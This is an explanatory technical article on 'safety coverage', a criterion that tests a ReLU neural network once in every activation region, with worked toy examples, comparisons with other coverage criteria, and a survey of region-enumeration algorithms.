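# Safety coverage: testing a ReLU neural network once in every activation region

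## ReLU networks, activation patterns and test coverage

Safety coverage is a criterion for judging a set of tests for a neural network built from ReLU neurons, simple units that are either on or off for any given input. It divides the space of possible inputs into boxes in which no neuron changes state, and requires at least one test in each box. The score is the share of boxes that contain a test. Huang's lecture slides, *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, credit the idea to a 2018 paper he wrote with Matthew Wicker and Marta Kwiatkowska.

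Engineers who certify aircraft software must show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly, and they have long-established measures for this. Those measures are of little use for a neural network, because the program that runs it repeats the same few lines of arithmetic for every neuron. A handful of inputs will usually execute every line, whatever the network learned in training. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) likewise argue in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that the program's control flow does not represent the learned knowledge, so it is not obvious what a tester should cover. In safety coverage, the tester covers the on/off states of the neurons.

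### The network

A feedforward network passes numbers forwards through a series of layers. The first layer holds the input, which for an image is typically one number per pixel. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which outputs the sum if it is at least zero and outputs zero otherwise. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The output layer also computes weighted sums, but without a ReLU, and its results are the network's scores. An image classifier has one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a function from inputs to scores.

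A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, so the set of all inputs is the unit square. It has a single output score, f:

- u1 = x1 + x2 − 1
- u2 = x1 − 0.5
- f = ReLU(u1) − 2·ReLU(u2) + 0.3

This example network is untrained, and its round numbers keep the arithmetic easy. For the input (0.6, 0.7), the first sum is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3 and the second is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Both are above zero, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and f = 0.3 − 2·0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. For (0.2, 0.3), the sums are −0.5 and −0.3. The ReLU turns both into zero, so f equals the constant 0.3.

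### On, off and exactly zero

A neuron is on for a given input if its sum is at least zero, and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input lists the state of every hidden neuron, and an activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. In the example network, the input (0.6, 0.7) has the pattern "both on" and (0.2, 0.3) has "both off".

Authors disagree about whether a neuron counts as on or off when its sum is exactly zero. Sun and colleagues count it as on. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, define it as on but treat it as off in their worked example. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, count it as off, as do Hinz and van de Geer (2021) in *Deep ReLU Programming*, who say the choice is arbitrary.

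Whether a neuron counts as active when its sum is "≥ 0" or only when it is "> 0" does not affect the output, because a neuron whose sum is zero outputs zero under either rule. Huybrechs (2025) writes the ReLU as an if-statement in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* and explains that both conditions define the same function because the ReLU is continuous, so its two branches agree at zero.

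A coverage score can depend on whether a neuron whose sum is exactly zero counts as on or off, even though the network's output does not. A toy network in Sun and colleagues' paper happens to show this. One of their other criteria requires a pair of tests between which no neuron in one layer changes state but a neuron in the next layer does. Their example pair is (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1). On the second input, one first-layer neuron has the sum −0.1 + 0.1, which is exactly zero. The pair qualifies only if zero counts as on, because the neuron then keeps its state. The example network also has a point where both sums are zero, at the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5). A test there belongs to the "both on" region, but would belong to "both off" if zero counted as off, though f is 0.3 either way.

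### Why one pattern means one formula

An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In a ReLU network every step is affine except the ReLU itself, and the ReLU is only awkward as long as nobody knows which way it will go. Once the pattern is fixed, an on neuron multiplies its sum by 1 and an off neuron multiplies its sum by 0. With two hidden layers the whole computation becomes

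f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

where the W's hold the weights, the b's hold the biases, and D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record the states. Everything on the right except x is now a constant. Multiplying out leaves one set of coefficients times x, plus one constant. Sudjianto and colleagues give the closed form for any number of layers and use it to read off, for each region, a linear model that an analyst can inspect.

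Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, inputs x and y, and no biases. The first-layer sums are x, y and −y. Under the pattern on, on, off, the layer outputs x, y and 0. The second-layer sums are then −x + y, y and 0, which pass through unchanged when that layer is also on, on, off. The output layer takes the first minus the second plus the third, so the network computes −x everywhere in the region where both layers have this pattern.

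The same trace gives the borders of the region. Each neuron's state corresponds to an inequality on its sum, and once the earlier states are fixed, that sum is affine in the input. An activation region is therefore the solution set of a system of linear inequalities, one for each hidden neuron. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that this set is a convex polyhedron, which has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves convexity, by induction on depth, for any activation function made of linear pieces. Two neighbouring regions have different patterns by definition, but the network may compute the same formula on both, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* points out.

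In the example network, the first neuron switches between off and on at the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, and the second at the vertical line x1 = 0.5. These lines cross at the centre of the square and divide it into four regions. In each region, the formula for f omits the terms of the neurons that are off. With both neurons on, f = (x1 + x2 − 1) − 2·(x1 − 0.5) + 0.3, which simplifies to x2 − x1 + 0.3.

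| Pattern | Corners | Area | Formula for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| Only u2 on | (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 1.3 − 2·x1 |
| Only u1 on | (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1) | 0.125 | x1 + x2 − 0.7 |
| Both on | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) | 0.375 | x2 − x1 + 0.3 |

The areas add up to 1, and all four formulas give 0.3 at the centre, as continuity requires. Points on a dividing line belong to the side where the neuron is on. For example, the corner (1, 0) touches the triangle in the second row but is a "both on" input, because u1 is zero there. Every region has a slanted side, so none is a box.

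### Tests, requirements and oracles

A test suite is a finite set of inputs on which a tester runs the network. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what the suite must exercise. In an ice cream example from University of Waterloo course slides, the criterion "cover all flavours" gives three requirements: chocolate, vanilla and mint. A suite's score is the share of the requirements it meets.

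Under some textbook definitions, such as that of Pezzè and Young (2007), a test suite satisfies a criterion only if at least one test meets each requirement and every test passes. The safety coverage score, as Sun and colleagues define it, does not require the tests to pass. It counts a box as covered if a test lies inside it, even if the test fails.

A test oracle is a means of telling whether the network's output on a test is correct, and so whether the test has passed. An ideal oracle for an image classifier would be a person who labels every image the tester can think of. Sun and colleagues consider this too expensive and use a substitute based on a set of correctly labelled images. A new image passes if it lies within a chosen distance of one of these images and the network gives both the same label.

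An adversarial example is an input that lies close to a correctly classified one but receives a different label. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 3 that a network classifies correctly, but labels as an 8 after a single pixel is turned black.

A safety property is a requirement on the output for every input in a stated set, whether or not anyone tests that input. In Huang's slides, the property is usually robustness around a given input, meaning that small perturbations of the input do not change the network's decision. The example network has a simpler requirement, that f be positive everywhere on the unit square. The oracle only has to check the sign of f, so the input (0.6, 0.7), with its score of 0.4, passes.

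### A pattern as an execution path

Safety coverage is closely related to path coverage in ordinary software testing. An if-statement makes a program choose between branches, and a path is one complete route through the program, with a definite choice at every if-statement. Path coverage requires a test for every path. The University of Washington lecture slide *Path coverage* gives an example that needs four tests, one for each combination of signs of two variables.

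In the lecture *Path coverage*, Gay (2016) calls path coverage the strongest metric in theory but generally impossible to achieve. Loops are the reason, because each extra iteration creates a new path. A program with loops therefore has infinitely many paths, as the software-testing researchers Frankl and Weyuker note. Limiting the number of iterations hardly helps. Gay shows a small program whose loop runs at most 20 times, yet which has 3,656,158,440,062,976 paths. Testing them all at a thousand tests per second would take about 116,000 years.

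The link to networks is that each ReLU is an if-statement. Written as a program, the example network looks like this:

```
u1 = x1 + x2 - 1
if u1 >= 0 then v1 = u1 else v1 = 0
u2 = x1 - 0.5
if u2 >= 0 then v2 = u2 else v2 = 0
f = v1 - 2*v2 + 0.3
```

There are two forks and four paths, and each path is one row of the table above. Huang states that each activation pattern corresponds to one execution path, and Sun and colleagues accordingly liken safety coverage to path coverage.

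Gopinath and colleagues translated a trained network with 784 input pixels and a few ten-neuron layers into a program of this kind. They then applied symbolic execution, a standard technique that runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. As symbolic execution follows a path through the program, it collects a path condition, the list of constraints that an input must satisfy to take that path. For a ReLU network, these constraints are the inequalities that bound the activation region.

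*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) works through a small example, tracking an affine function and a path condition through the network layer by layer. The first layer computes the sums x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. Taking the first ReLU as on adds the condition x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Taking the second as off tightens that to x1 − x2 > 0 and sets the second entry to zero. The output layer then receives the pair (x1 − x2, 0) and the condition x1 − x2 > 0, which defines the exact set of inputs for which the pair is correct.

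Feedforward networks are in one respect easier to test than ordinary programs, because they have no loops whose length depends on the input, so the number of paths is finite. A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2^n activation patterns. Some of these may never occur, just as a program can contain paths that no input takes. Hinz and van de Geer give an example with two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, where seven of the eight patterns occur. The missing pattern has both first-layer neurons off and the last neuron on. It can't occur because when both first-layer neurons are off, the last neuron receives only its bias of −1 and is therefore off.

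In ordinary code, the branches of an if-statement can give very different results on either side of the condition. A ReLU network cannot represent such a jump, as Huybrechs notes, because its output is always continuous. The outputs of neighbouring regions must therefore match along their shared border.

The output can still vary widely within an activation region, and two inputs in the same region can receive different labels. Gopinath and colleagues searched for single-pixel attacks in which the altered image had the same activation pattern as the original up to the output layer, and they still found images that received a different label.

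## Choosing the definition: three versions of safety coverage

A safety coverage score depends on which boxes the tester counts. Sun and colleagues set out the formal criterion in a few lines. For a network N they write Rec(N) for a set of boxes, each with a single activation pattern throughout. The score of a test suite T is then

M_S(N, T) = (number of boxes in Rec(N) that contain a test from T) ÷ (number of boxes in Rec(N))

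The definition restricts each box but doesn't specify how many boxes there are, how large they are or whether together they fill the input space. No activation region in the example network is a box, so the tester has to choose which boxes to use. The tester could place one small box in each of the four regions, or cut the unit square into 16 squares of side 0.25 and keep those on which no neuron changes state. The diagonal x1 + x2 = 1 passes through the interior of four of these squares. If points on an edge between two squares are assigned to the upper or right-hand one, 12 boxes remain: five in the "both off" region, five in "both on" and one in each triangle.

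Suppose a suite has four tests, one in each region, and each test lies inside both a small box and a square. The suite scores 4/4 with the small boxes and 4/12, or 33%, with the squares, even though both sets of boxes satisfy the definition.

Part of the wording suggests a stricter reading, in which a box contains all the inputs that share a pattern. Under this reading, the example network would have no boxes.

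Region coverage, which is often simpler, ignores the boxes and measures the share of activation regions that contain at least one test. Full safety coverage implies full region coverage if every region contains a chosen box. The reverse is false, as the score of 33% shows.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) repeats the definition almost word for word. It uses a general scheme in which each criterion has a list of objectives and a rule for when a test meets one. Here the objectives are the boxes. Huang and colleagues also scale every input to between 0 and 1, whereas Sun and colleagues allow any real number. This matters because some regions of an unlimited input space stretch to infinity, and no finite set of ordinary boxes can fill them. Huang and colleagues add that there are different ways to define the boxes.

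### The grid of altered images

Both papers credit the criterion to the 2018 conference paper named in Huang's slides, which first appeared as a preprint in 2017. Xiaowei Huang is an author of all three papers, so the credit comes from someone who knew the original well. But the original, *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), describes a different method, a black-box search for adversarial examples that uses no knowledge of the network's weights or architecture.

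The search starts from one image, in which an image-processing algorithm, SIFT, finds the visually prominent points. The search is then a game between two players. One player chooses a prominent point, and the other chooses pixels there and raises or lowers their values by a fixed amount τ. The game ends when the network mislabels the image or when the image is more than a set distance from the original.

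Every image the game can reach differs from the original by a whole-number multiple of τ in each input dimension, so these images lie on a grid. Wicker and colleagues argue that if the grid is fine enough for the network, searching all of it shows whether an adversarial example exists within the set distance. Their argument places a small neighbourhood around each grid image, defined only by distance, which is the closest thing in the paper to a box. Neither the main text nor the appendices use activation patterns or define a coverage score. ReLU appears only in descriptions of network architectures and of other researchers' methods.

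If we draw a small cube around each grid image, testing the grid means running one test per cube, which probably explains the later reading. But a neuron may change state inside a cube, and a black-box method can't detect that.

In the example network, a tester can complete the grid and still miss an activation region. With a starting point of (0.3, 0.3), τ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.5 on the change in each input, the grid has four points in the unit square: (0.3, 0.3), (0.8, 0.3), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8). None of them lies in the region where only u2 is on.

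Testing every point in a grid is infeasible for real images. In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues simplified the moves so that a chosen pixel jumps to its lowest or highest permitted value. Even with two values per pixel, a 784-pixel image has 2^784 versions. Their main comparison allowed about a minute per image, which is long enough to sample the grid but not nearly long enough to finish it.

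### Boxes that ignore the network

In 2018, Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill, two of Sun's co-authors, proposed another way of drawing boxes, called "boxing clever". According to Huang and colleagues, they first intended it for designing training sets, and it divides the input space into representative boxes. Sun and colleagues add that it focuses on the distribution of the training data. By these descriptions, the boxes depend on the data and the designer's judgement, so replacing the network would not change them.

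Suppose a tester splits the unit square into quarters at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5 and uses them as the representative boxes. The tests (0.2, 0.2), (0.1, 0.6), (0.9, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.8) cover all four boxes. In the example network, however, the first two tests turn both neurons off and the last two turn both on, so the suite reaches only two of the four activation patterns. That is acceptable for a technique meant to examine data, but a score of 100% on such boxes doesn't show how many activation patterns were tested.

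| Version | What the tester must know about the network | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Same-pattern boxes, as in Sun and colleagues | All weights and biases, to work out where neurons change state | At least one test lies in every box of the chosen set |
| Grid of altered images, as in Wicker and colleagues | Its outputs; for a guarantee, also a bound on how fast they change and the smallest confidence gap at a change of class | The tester has tried every grid image within a set distance of one original |
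| "Boxing clever", by Ashmore and Hill | Nothing | The suite represents every part of the input space that the designer marked out |

### Neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage

Of the three versions, only same-pattern boxes depend on neuron states, so this is the one to compare with other criteria based on those states.

The simplest of them is neuron coverage, the share of hidden neurons that at least one test switches on. Pei and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. Huang and colleagues liken it to statement coverage in ordinary software, where every line has to run at least once. Neuron coverage is very easy to satisfy. In the example network, the input (0.6, 0.9) gives the sums 0.5 and 0.1, which switch on both neurons, so this single test achieves 100% neuron coverage. The same test lies in only one of the four regions, so region coverage is 25%, and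 full region coverage takes four tests.

Sun and colleagues wanted a criterion that was more demanding than neuron coverage but took less work than safety coverage. They adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and which guidance for aircraft software applies to the most critical programs. Their example is the decision "((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)", which has three conditions. To show that a > 3 matters on its own, a tester needs two tests between which that condition and the decision both change while the other two conditions stay the same. If b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 4 in both tests, the decision is true exactly when a > 3. Four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each of the three conditions matters on its own.

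Sign-sign coverage carries this over to neurons. A neuron in one hidden layer plays the part of the condition, and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Two tests achieve the objective for that pair of neurons if:

- the condition neuron changes state between the tests,
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its state, and
- the decision neuron changes state.

Sun and colleagues also allow groups of neurons instead of single neurons. The score is the share of pairs for which the suite contains two such tests. The example network has only one hidden layer, so it has no pairs of hidden neurons to test.

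In the toy network from Sun and colleagues' paper, the three first-layer sums are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 on the input (0.1, 0), and −1, 2 and −1 on (0, −1). Only the first neuron changes state, provided that a sum of exactly zero counts as on. In the next layer, the first neuron's sum falls from 0.8 to −14 and the third neuron's rises from −0.4 to 8. Both change state, so the two tests achieve two objectives, one for each of these decision neurons.

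The criteria differ enormously in their number of objectives. One of the networks that Sun and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. For this network, neuron coverage has 152 objectives, one per hidden neuron. Sign-sign coverage has 67·22 + 22·63 = 2,860, one per pair of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. The number of conceivable activation patterns is 2^152, or about 5.7 × 10^45.

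### When one criterion is weaker than another

Sun and colleagues call a criterion M1 weaker than a criterion M2 if every test suite that scores 100% on M2 also scores 100% on M1. In the journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues also use the phrase "subsumed by".

The relation applies only to full scores. When a score is partial, either measure can be higher. In the example network, the single test (0.6, 0.9) scores 100% on neuron coverage and 25% on region coverage. The single test (0.2, 0.3) leaves both neurons off, so it scores 0% on neuron coverage but still 25% on region coverage.

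Neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage in a network with at least two hidden layers. A suite that achieves every sign-sign objective makes every hidden neuron change state between two tests. The neuron must be on in one of those tests, so the suite also achieves neuron coverage.

Sun and colleagues place sign-sign coverage below safety coverage. Suppose a suite has a test in every activation region, including regions that are only a line or a point. Take any sign-sign objective that some pair of inputs, a and b, achieves. The suite contains a test a′ in the same region as a, and a test b′ in the same region as b. The objective's three conditions depend only on the states of neurons, which are the same for a′ as for a and for b′ as for b, so a′ and b′ achieve the objective too. Full region coverage therefore achieves every achievable sign-sign objective. The same argument applies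 to any other criterion whose objectives depend only on activation patterns, including neuron coverage.

It fails when a criterion depends on the size of a neuron's output. Sun and colleagues discuss several such criteria. Multisection neuron coverage divides the range of a neuron's values on the training data into equal sections and requires a test in each. Suppose the first neuron's output in the example network ranges from 0 to 1 on the training data, and the tester divides that range into ten sections. Full region coverage needs only four tests, which can reach at most four of the ten sections.

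Similarly, neuron boundary coverage requires a test on which a neuron's output exceeds its highest value on the training data. If that highest value is 0.5 for the first neuron, the input (0.9, 0.9) meets the objective with an output of 0.8. The input (0.6, 0.7) has the same activation pattern but an output of only 0.3, so a tester who picked it would cover the "both on" region without meeting the objective.

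Sign-sign coverage is one of a family of four criteria. In the other three, a change of value replaces the change of state for the condition neuron, the decision neuron or both. The developer sets how large the change must be. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum to at least double for one criterion and to grow at least fivefold for another, and they admit that these thresholds were experimental. A suite with one test per region may contain no pair of tests that differ by that much, so full region coverage does not guarantee full scores on these three criteria.

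One sentence in the paper conflicts with this ordering. The introduction excludes safety coverage from the existing criteria that are special cases of the new family, but a later passage cites the paper by Wicker and colleagues among those special cases. The citation is probably a wrong reference number, even though it also appears in the journal version, because the comparison a few lines later ranks safety coverage above sign-sign coverage.

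### Neurons that never switch on

The ordering can fail when a criterion includes objectives that no input can meet. Add a third hidden neuron to the example network, with the sum u3 = x1 + x2 − 3. On the unit square this sum is never higher than −1, so the neuron is always off. The square still has the same four regions, and four tests still give full region coverage, the supposedly stronger criterion. But neuron coverage, the supposedly weaker one, cannot rise above 2/3, because only two of the three neurons can switch on.

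A neuron that is always off keeps both neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage below 100%, because it never changes state and every sign-sign objective that involves it therefore fails. This is consistent with the ordering of those two criteria, but it contradicts the claim that sign-sign coverage is weaker than safety coverage. In a network with two hidden layers, one such neuron keeps sign-sign coverage below 100% however many tests the tester adds, while region coverage can still be complete.

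Removing unreachable objectives from the count fixes this. Neuron coverage then requires only neurons that some input switches on, and sign-sign coverage requires only pairs that some two inputs can achieve, so the argument from regions holds without exceptions. Adding unreachable patterns to the region count would also restore the ordering, but it would make the score useless. The example network with its third neuron has eight conceivable patterns, only four of which occur, so region coverage could never exceed 50%.

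Unreachable objectives also make a partial score hard to interpret. Across the ten digit-recognition networks that Sun and colleagues tested, sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and the three lowest scores all came from networks with five hidden layers. They observed that pairs deeper in a network can be harder to cover and suggested starting the search from a larger set of images. More images would help if the search missed tests that exist, but they can't bring the score to 100% if some of the missing pairs are impossible to cover.

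### Did anyone prove that full safety coverage is NP-hard?

Sun and colleagues write in the preprint that Wicker and colleagues showed that full safety coverage is "difficult to achieve (NP-hard)". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

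Wicker and colleagues do not prove this. Their complexity result is about deciding whether an adversarial example of a given class exists near a given image. They state that this can be done in time polynomial in the size of the game model, but the model has roughly P^h states, where P is the number of input dimensions and h is the length of the longest unfinished game. They put the number of states at about 1000^20, or 10^60, for small images such as handwritten digits, and at about 50,000^100, or 10^470, for the larger photographs of the ImageNet competition.

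An algorithm can therefore run in polynomial time in the size of the model and still be too slow to use in practice. That is a good reason to call the task difficult, but it does not show that the task is NP-hard. One method's running time shows only that the task can be done in that time. A proof of NP-hardness has to apply to every method, and it usually works by translating a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. Wicker and colleagues give no such translation, and their paper does not discuss the task of finding one test for every same-pattern box.

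Hardness results exist for verification, which means proving that a safety property holds. Huang and colleagues credit them to Katz and colleagues (2017), who measured problem size by the number of hidden neurons, and to Ruan and colleagues (2018), who used the number of input dimensions. Kwiatkowska and Huang worked with Ruan on the 2018 paper, so the preprint may cite the wrong source for the result, though this is only a guess.

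In the journal version, Sun and colleagues dropped the term "NP-hard" and wrote only that full safety coverage is difficult to achieve. They still call one test per box computationally intractable, and attribute this to the high dimensionality of neural networks. The difficulty for a particular network depends largely on its number of activation regions, because a suite that reaches every region needs at least one test for each.

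## Finding and counting the activation regions

Testing every activation region requires a way to describe a region and a method for finding all of them. Linear inequalities describe each region, and standard software can work with them.

### Writing a region as inequalities

Every hidden neuron contributes one inequality, and the limits on the inputs contribute the rest. In the example network, the triangle where only u2 is on has this list:

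- u1 is off: x1 + x2 < 1
- u2 is on: x1 ≥ 0.5
- input limits: 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

With a single hidden layer, the tester can read the inequalities straight from the weights and biases. In later layers, a neuron's inequality depends on which earlier neurons are on. The small network from Hinz and van de Geer, in which seven of the eight patterns occur, is a convenient example. The sums in its first layer are x1 − x2 and x1 + x2. A single neuron in the second layer adds the two outputs and subtracts 1, so the condition for it to be on takes four forms:

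- both first-layer neurons on: 2·x1 ≥ 1
- only the first on: x1 − x2 ≥ 1
- only the second on: x1 + x2 ≥ 1
- neither on: −1 ≥ 0, which is impossible

The border where this neuron switches is therefore a line with two kinks, where it meets the first-layer lines. The pieces join at these kinks. For instance, 2·x1 and x1 + x2 are equal on the line x1 = x2.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula for the inequalities in a network of any depth. The formula allows a neuron's sum to be exactly zero whether the neuron is active or inactive, so an input on a border belongs to the regions on both sides. This suits optimisation software, which generally can't handle strict inequalities, but a coverage score has to assign each test to one region.

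Each inequality restricts the region to one side of a flat surface, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. If two inputs lie on the permitted side, so does every input between them, so the region is convex. The limits on the inputs keep the region finite, which makes it a polytope, a finite convex shape with flat sides.

### Checking whether a pattern occurs

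Not every activation pattern has a region. To check whether a given pattern has one, software can solve a linear program, which is the problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) give the solver the inequalities for the neurons and the input domain, and it searches for an input that satisfies them all. They call such an input a witness point. If there is none, the pattern never occurs.

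Because the solver treats "<" as "≤", it may accept a pattern whose inequalities all hold only on a border. To check for this, the tester adds a variable t, requires every on neuron's sum to be at least t and every off neuron's sum to be at most −t, and then maximises t. Any neuron whose sum is zero throughout the region has to be left out, since it would hold t at zero. If the largest t is positive, the region has an interior.

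For the pattern "only u2 on", the two conditions are 1 − x1 − x2 ≥ t and x1 − 0.5 ≥ t. Adding them gives 0.5 − x2 ≥ 2t, so t is largest when x2 = 0. The solver returns t = 0.25 at the input (0.75, 0), and this input could also serve as a test.

By contrast, the third neuron from the previous section is always off, so the largest t is negative for any pattern with u3 on, and the solver rejects the pattern.

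Checking all 2^n patterns takes four linear programs for the example network and about a million for a network with 20 hidden neurons. It is infeasible for the digit-recognition network, which has 152 hidden neurons. Practical methods avoid checking most of the patterns that never occur.

### Walking from region to region

One approach starts in a single region and explores outwards. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, proceed as follows:

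1. Run the network on an input that is not on a border, and record its activation pattern.
2. Write out the inequalities for that pattern.
3. Find the inequalities that form true borders. To test one, drop it and maximise its left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum stays within the old limit, the inequality was redundant.
4. Cross each true border and work out the pattern on the other side.
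5. Repeat from step 2 for every new pattern until none is left.

In the example network, the input (0.2, 0.3) has both neurons off, so its region satisfies x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ 0.5. The diagonal x1 + x2 = 1 and the vertical line x1 = 0.5 are both true borders, because x1 + x2 could reach 1.5 without the first inequality and x1 could reach 1 without the second. If the network includes the third neuron, its inequality x1 + x2 ≤ 3 is redundant, because the sum can't exceed 1 in this region. Crossing the diagonal leads to "only u1 on", and crossing the vertical line leads to "only u2 on". Both of these regions border "both on", which is the last region to visit.

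Step 3 can require one linear program per neuron for every region. To reduce this work, Vincent and Schwager first run a quick check that removes up to 90% of the redundant inequalities.

Step 4 is difficult because several neurons can switch at the same border. In Stargalla and colleagues' network with two layers of three neurons, crossing the line y = 0 from above where x is negative changes the state of five of the six neurons. Vincent and Schwager prove that neurons can change state only if their own switching surfaces coincide with the border, so the algorithm only has to recheck those neurons.

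The walk reaches every region that has an interior, because a chain of neighbours connects any two of them. It can also find a safety violation before it has visited every region. Vincent and Schwager tested the walk on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that issue collision warnings for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Two of the networks broke a safety property, and the walk found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest exact layer-by-layer method took five to seven seconds. On two networks that satisfied the property, the walk had to cover the whole domain and took about twice as long as that method.

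### Splitting the domain one neuron at a time

The other main approach starts with the whole domain and divides it. The algorithm in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) takes the first-layer neurons one by one. For each piece found so far, a linear program checks whether the next neuron's hyperplane passes through it. If it does, the algorithm splits the piece in two. Once the first layer is finished, each piece has its own formula for the second-layer sums, and the algorithm repeats the procedure inside each piece.

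Balestriero and LeCun compared enumeration with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and records each new activation pattern, giving both methods the same computing time. For a single layer of 128 neurons with random weights and eight input dimensions, enumeration found 386,566 regions, while sampling found about 35% of them. With two input dimensions, sampling found all 127 regions. Sampling finds large regions quickly but easily misses small ones, and the computing time needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

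They report 127 regions, but 128 different lines divide an infinite plane into at least 129, so their counts probably cover only a limited part of the input space.

Drammis and colleagues split the work among 99 parallel workers. Their networks classify images of handwritten characters and have more inputs than first-layer neurons, so almost every first-layer pattern occurs and checking them all wastes little work. Each first-layer pattern is a separate task, and a worker finds all the second-layer regions inside it.

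The largest networks, with two hidden layers of 15 neurons each, had over a hundred million regions. Adding two neurons to each layer raised both the number of regions and the running time roughly tenfold. One network with 441 input pixels required 2^15 = 32,768 tasks, which took 43 seconds each on average. That is about 16 days of computing, or four hours when split among 99 workers.

The tasks varied a lot in length. Drammis and colleagues found that the second layer cuts a first-layer region into more pieces when more first-layer neurons are on. An off neuron passes on a constant zero, so the second-layer sums can vary in fewer ways when many neurons are off.

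Stargalla and colleagues list two newer algorithms. The one by Gaines and Bi (2026) also moves from neighbour to neighbour. The one by Lezeau and colleagues (2026) returns larger shapes, each a union of polytopes on which the network computes a single formula.

### What counts as one region

Two exact algorithms can give different totals for the same network if they count different things. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a "linear region" in the literature and illustrate them with their six-neuron network. It has:

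- seven activation patterns, if a sum of exactly zero counts as off
- five activation regions with an interior
- four regions in the smallest division into convex pieces with one formula each
- three different formulas: 0, −x and −y

Two of the seven patterns have regions that are only half-lines on y = 0. If a sum of exactly zero counts as on, the total rises to eight, because the origin gets its own pattern. The five regions with an interior are the same under both conventions.

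For safety coverage, the relevant count is one of the first two, because counting by formula would merge regions with different patterns and defeat the purpose of the criterion. Regions without an interior are hard to test because they can't contain a box with any width, a random input will almost never land in one, and a walk between neighbours skips them. A tester who reports a score should therefore say whether the total includes these regions.

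### The maximum for one hidden layer

A tester can work out the largest possible number of regions without enumerating them. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron divides the plane with a line. A new line crosses each of the m existing lines at most once, so they cut it into at most m + 1 segments, and each segment splits one region in two. The maximum therefore goes from 1 region to 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and for m lines it is 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2.

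For the example network, this bound is 4, which is also the actual number of regions. For 20 neurons, it is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, so at most about 0.02% of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 conceivable patterns occur.

The same argument works in higher dimensions. A new hyperplane gains as many regions as the old hyperplanes cut out on its surface, which has one dimension fewer. For m neurons and n inputs, the maximum is

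C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of m.

If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^m. A layer of 100 neurons that receives a 784-pixel image can therefore have 2^100 regions, or about 1.27 × 10^30. This happens, for example, if each neuron depends on a single, different pixel and switches on when that pixel is at least 0.5. The 100 pixels can vary independently, so every pattern of on and off neurons occurs. At a billion tests per second, testing every region once would take about 40 trillion years.

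### What depth adds

Extra layers can multiply the number of regions. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons in each hidden layer. The first layer has the sums x and x − 0.5, and the next layer receives the combination

g = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, g rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The next layer does to g what the first layer did to x, using the sums g and g − 0.5. Since g passes 0.5 twice, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, the neuron with the sum g − 0.5 switches twice. One layer produces two regions, two layers produce four, and three produce eight. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 2^10 = 1,024 regions, while a single layer of 20 neurons with one input can produce at most 21.

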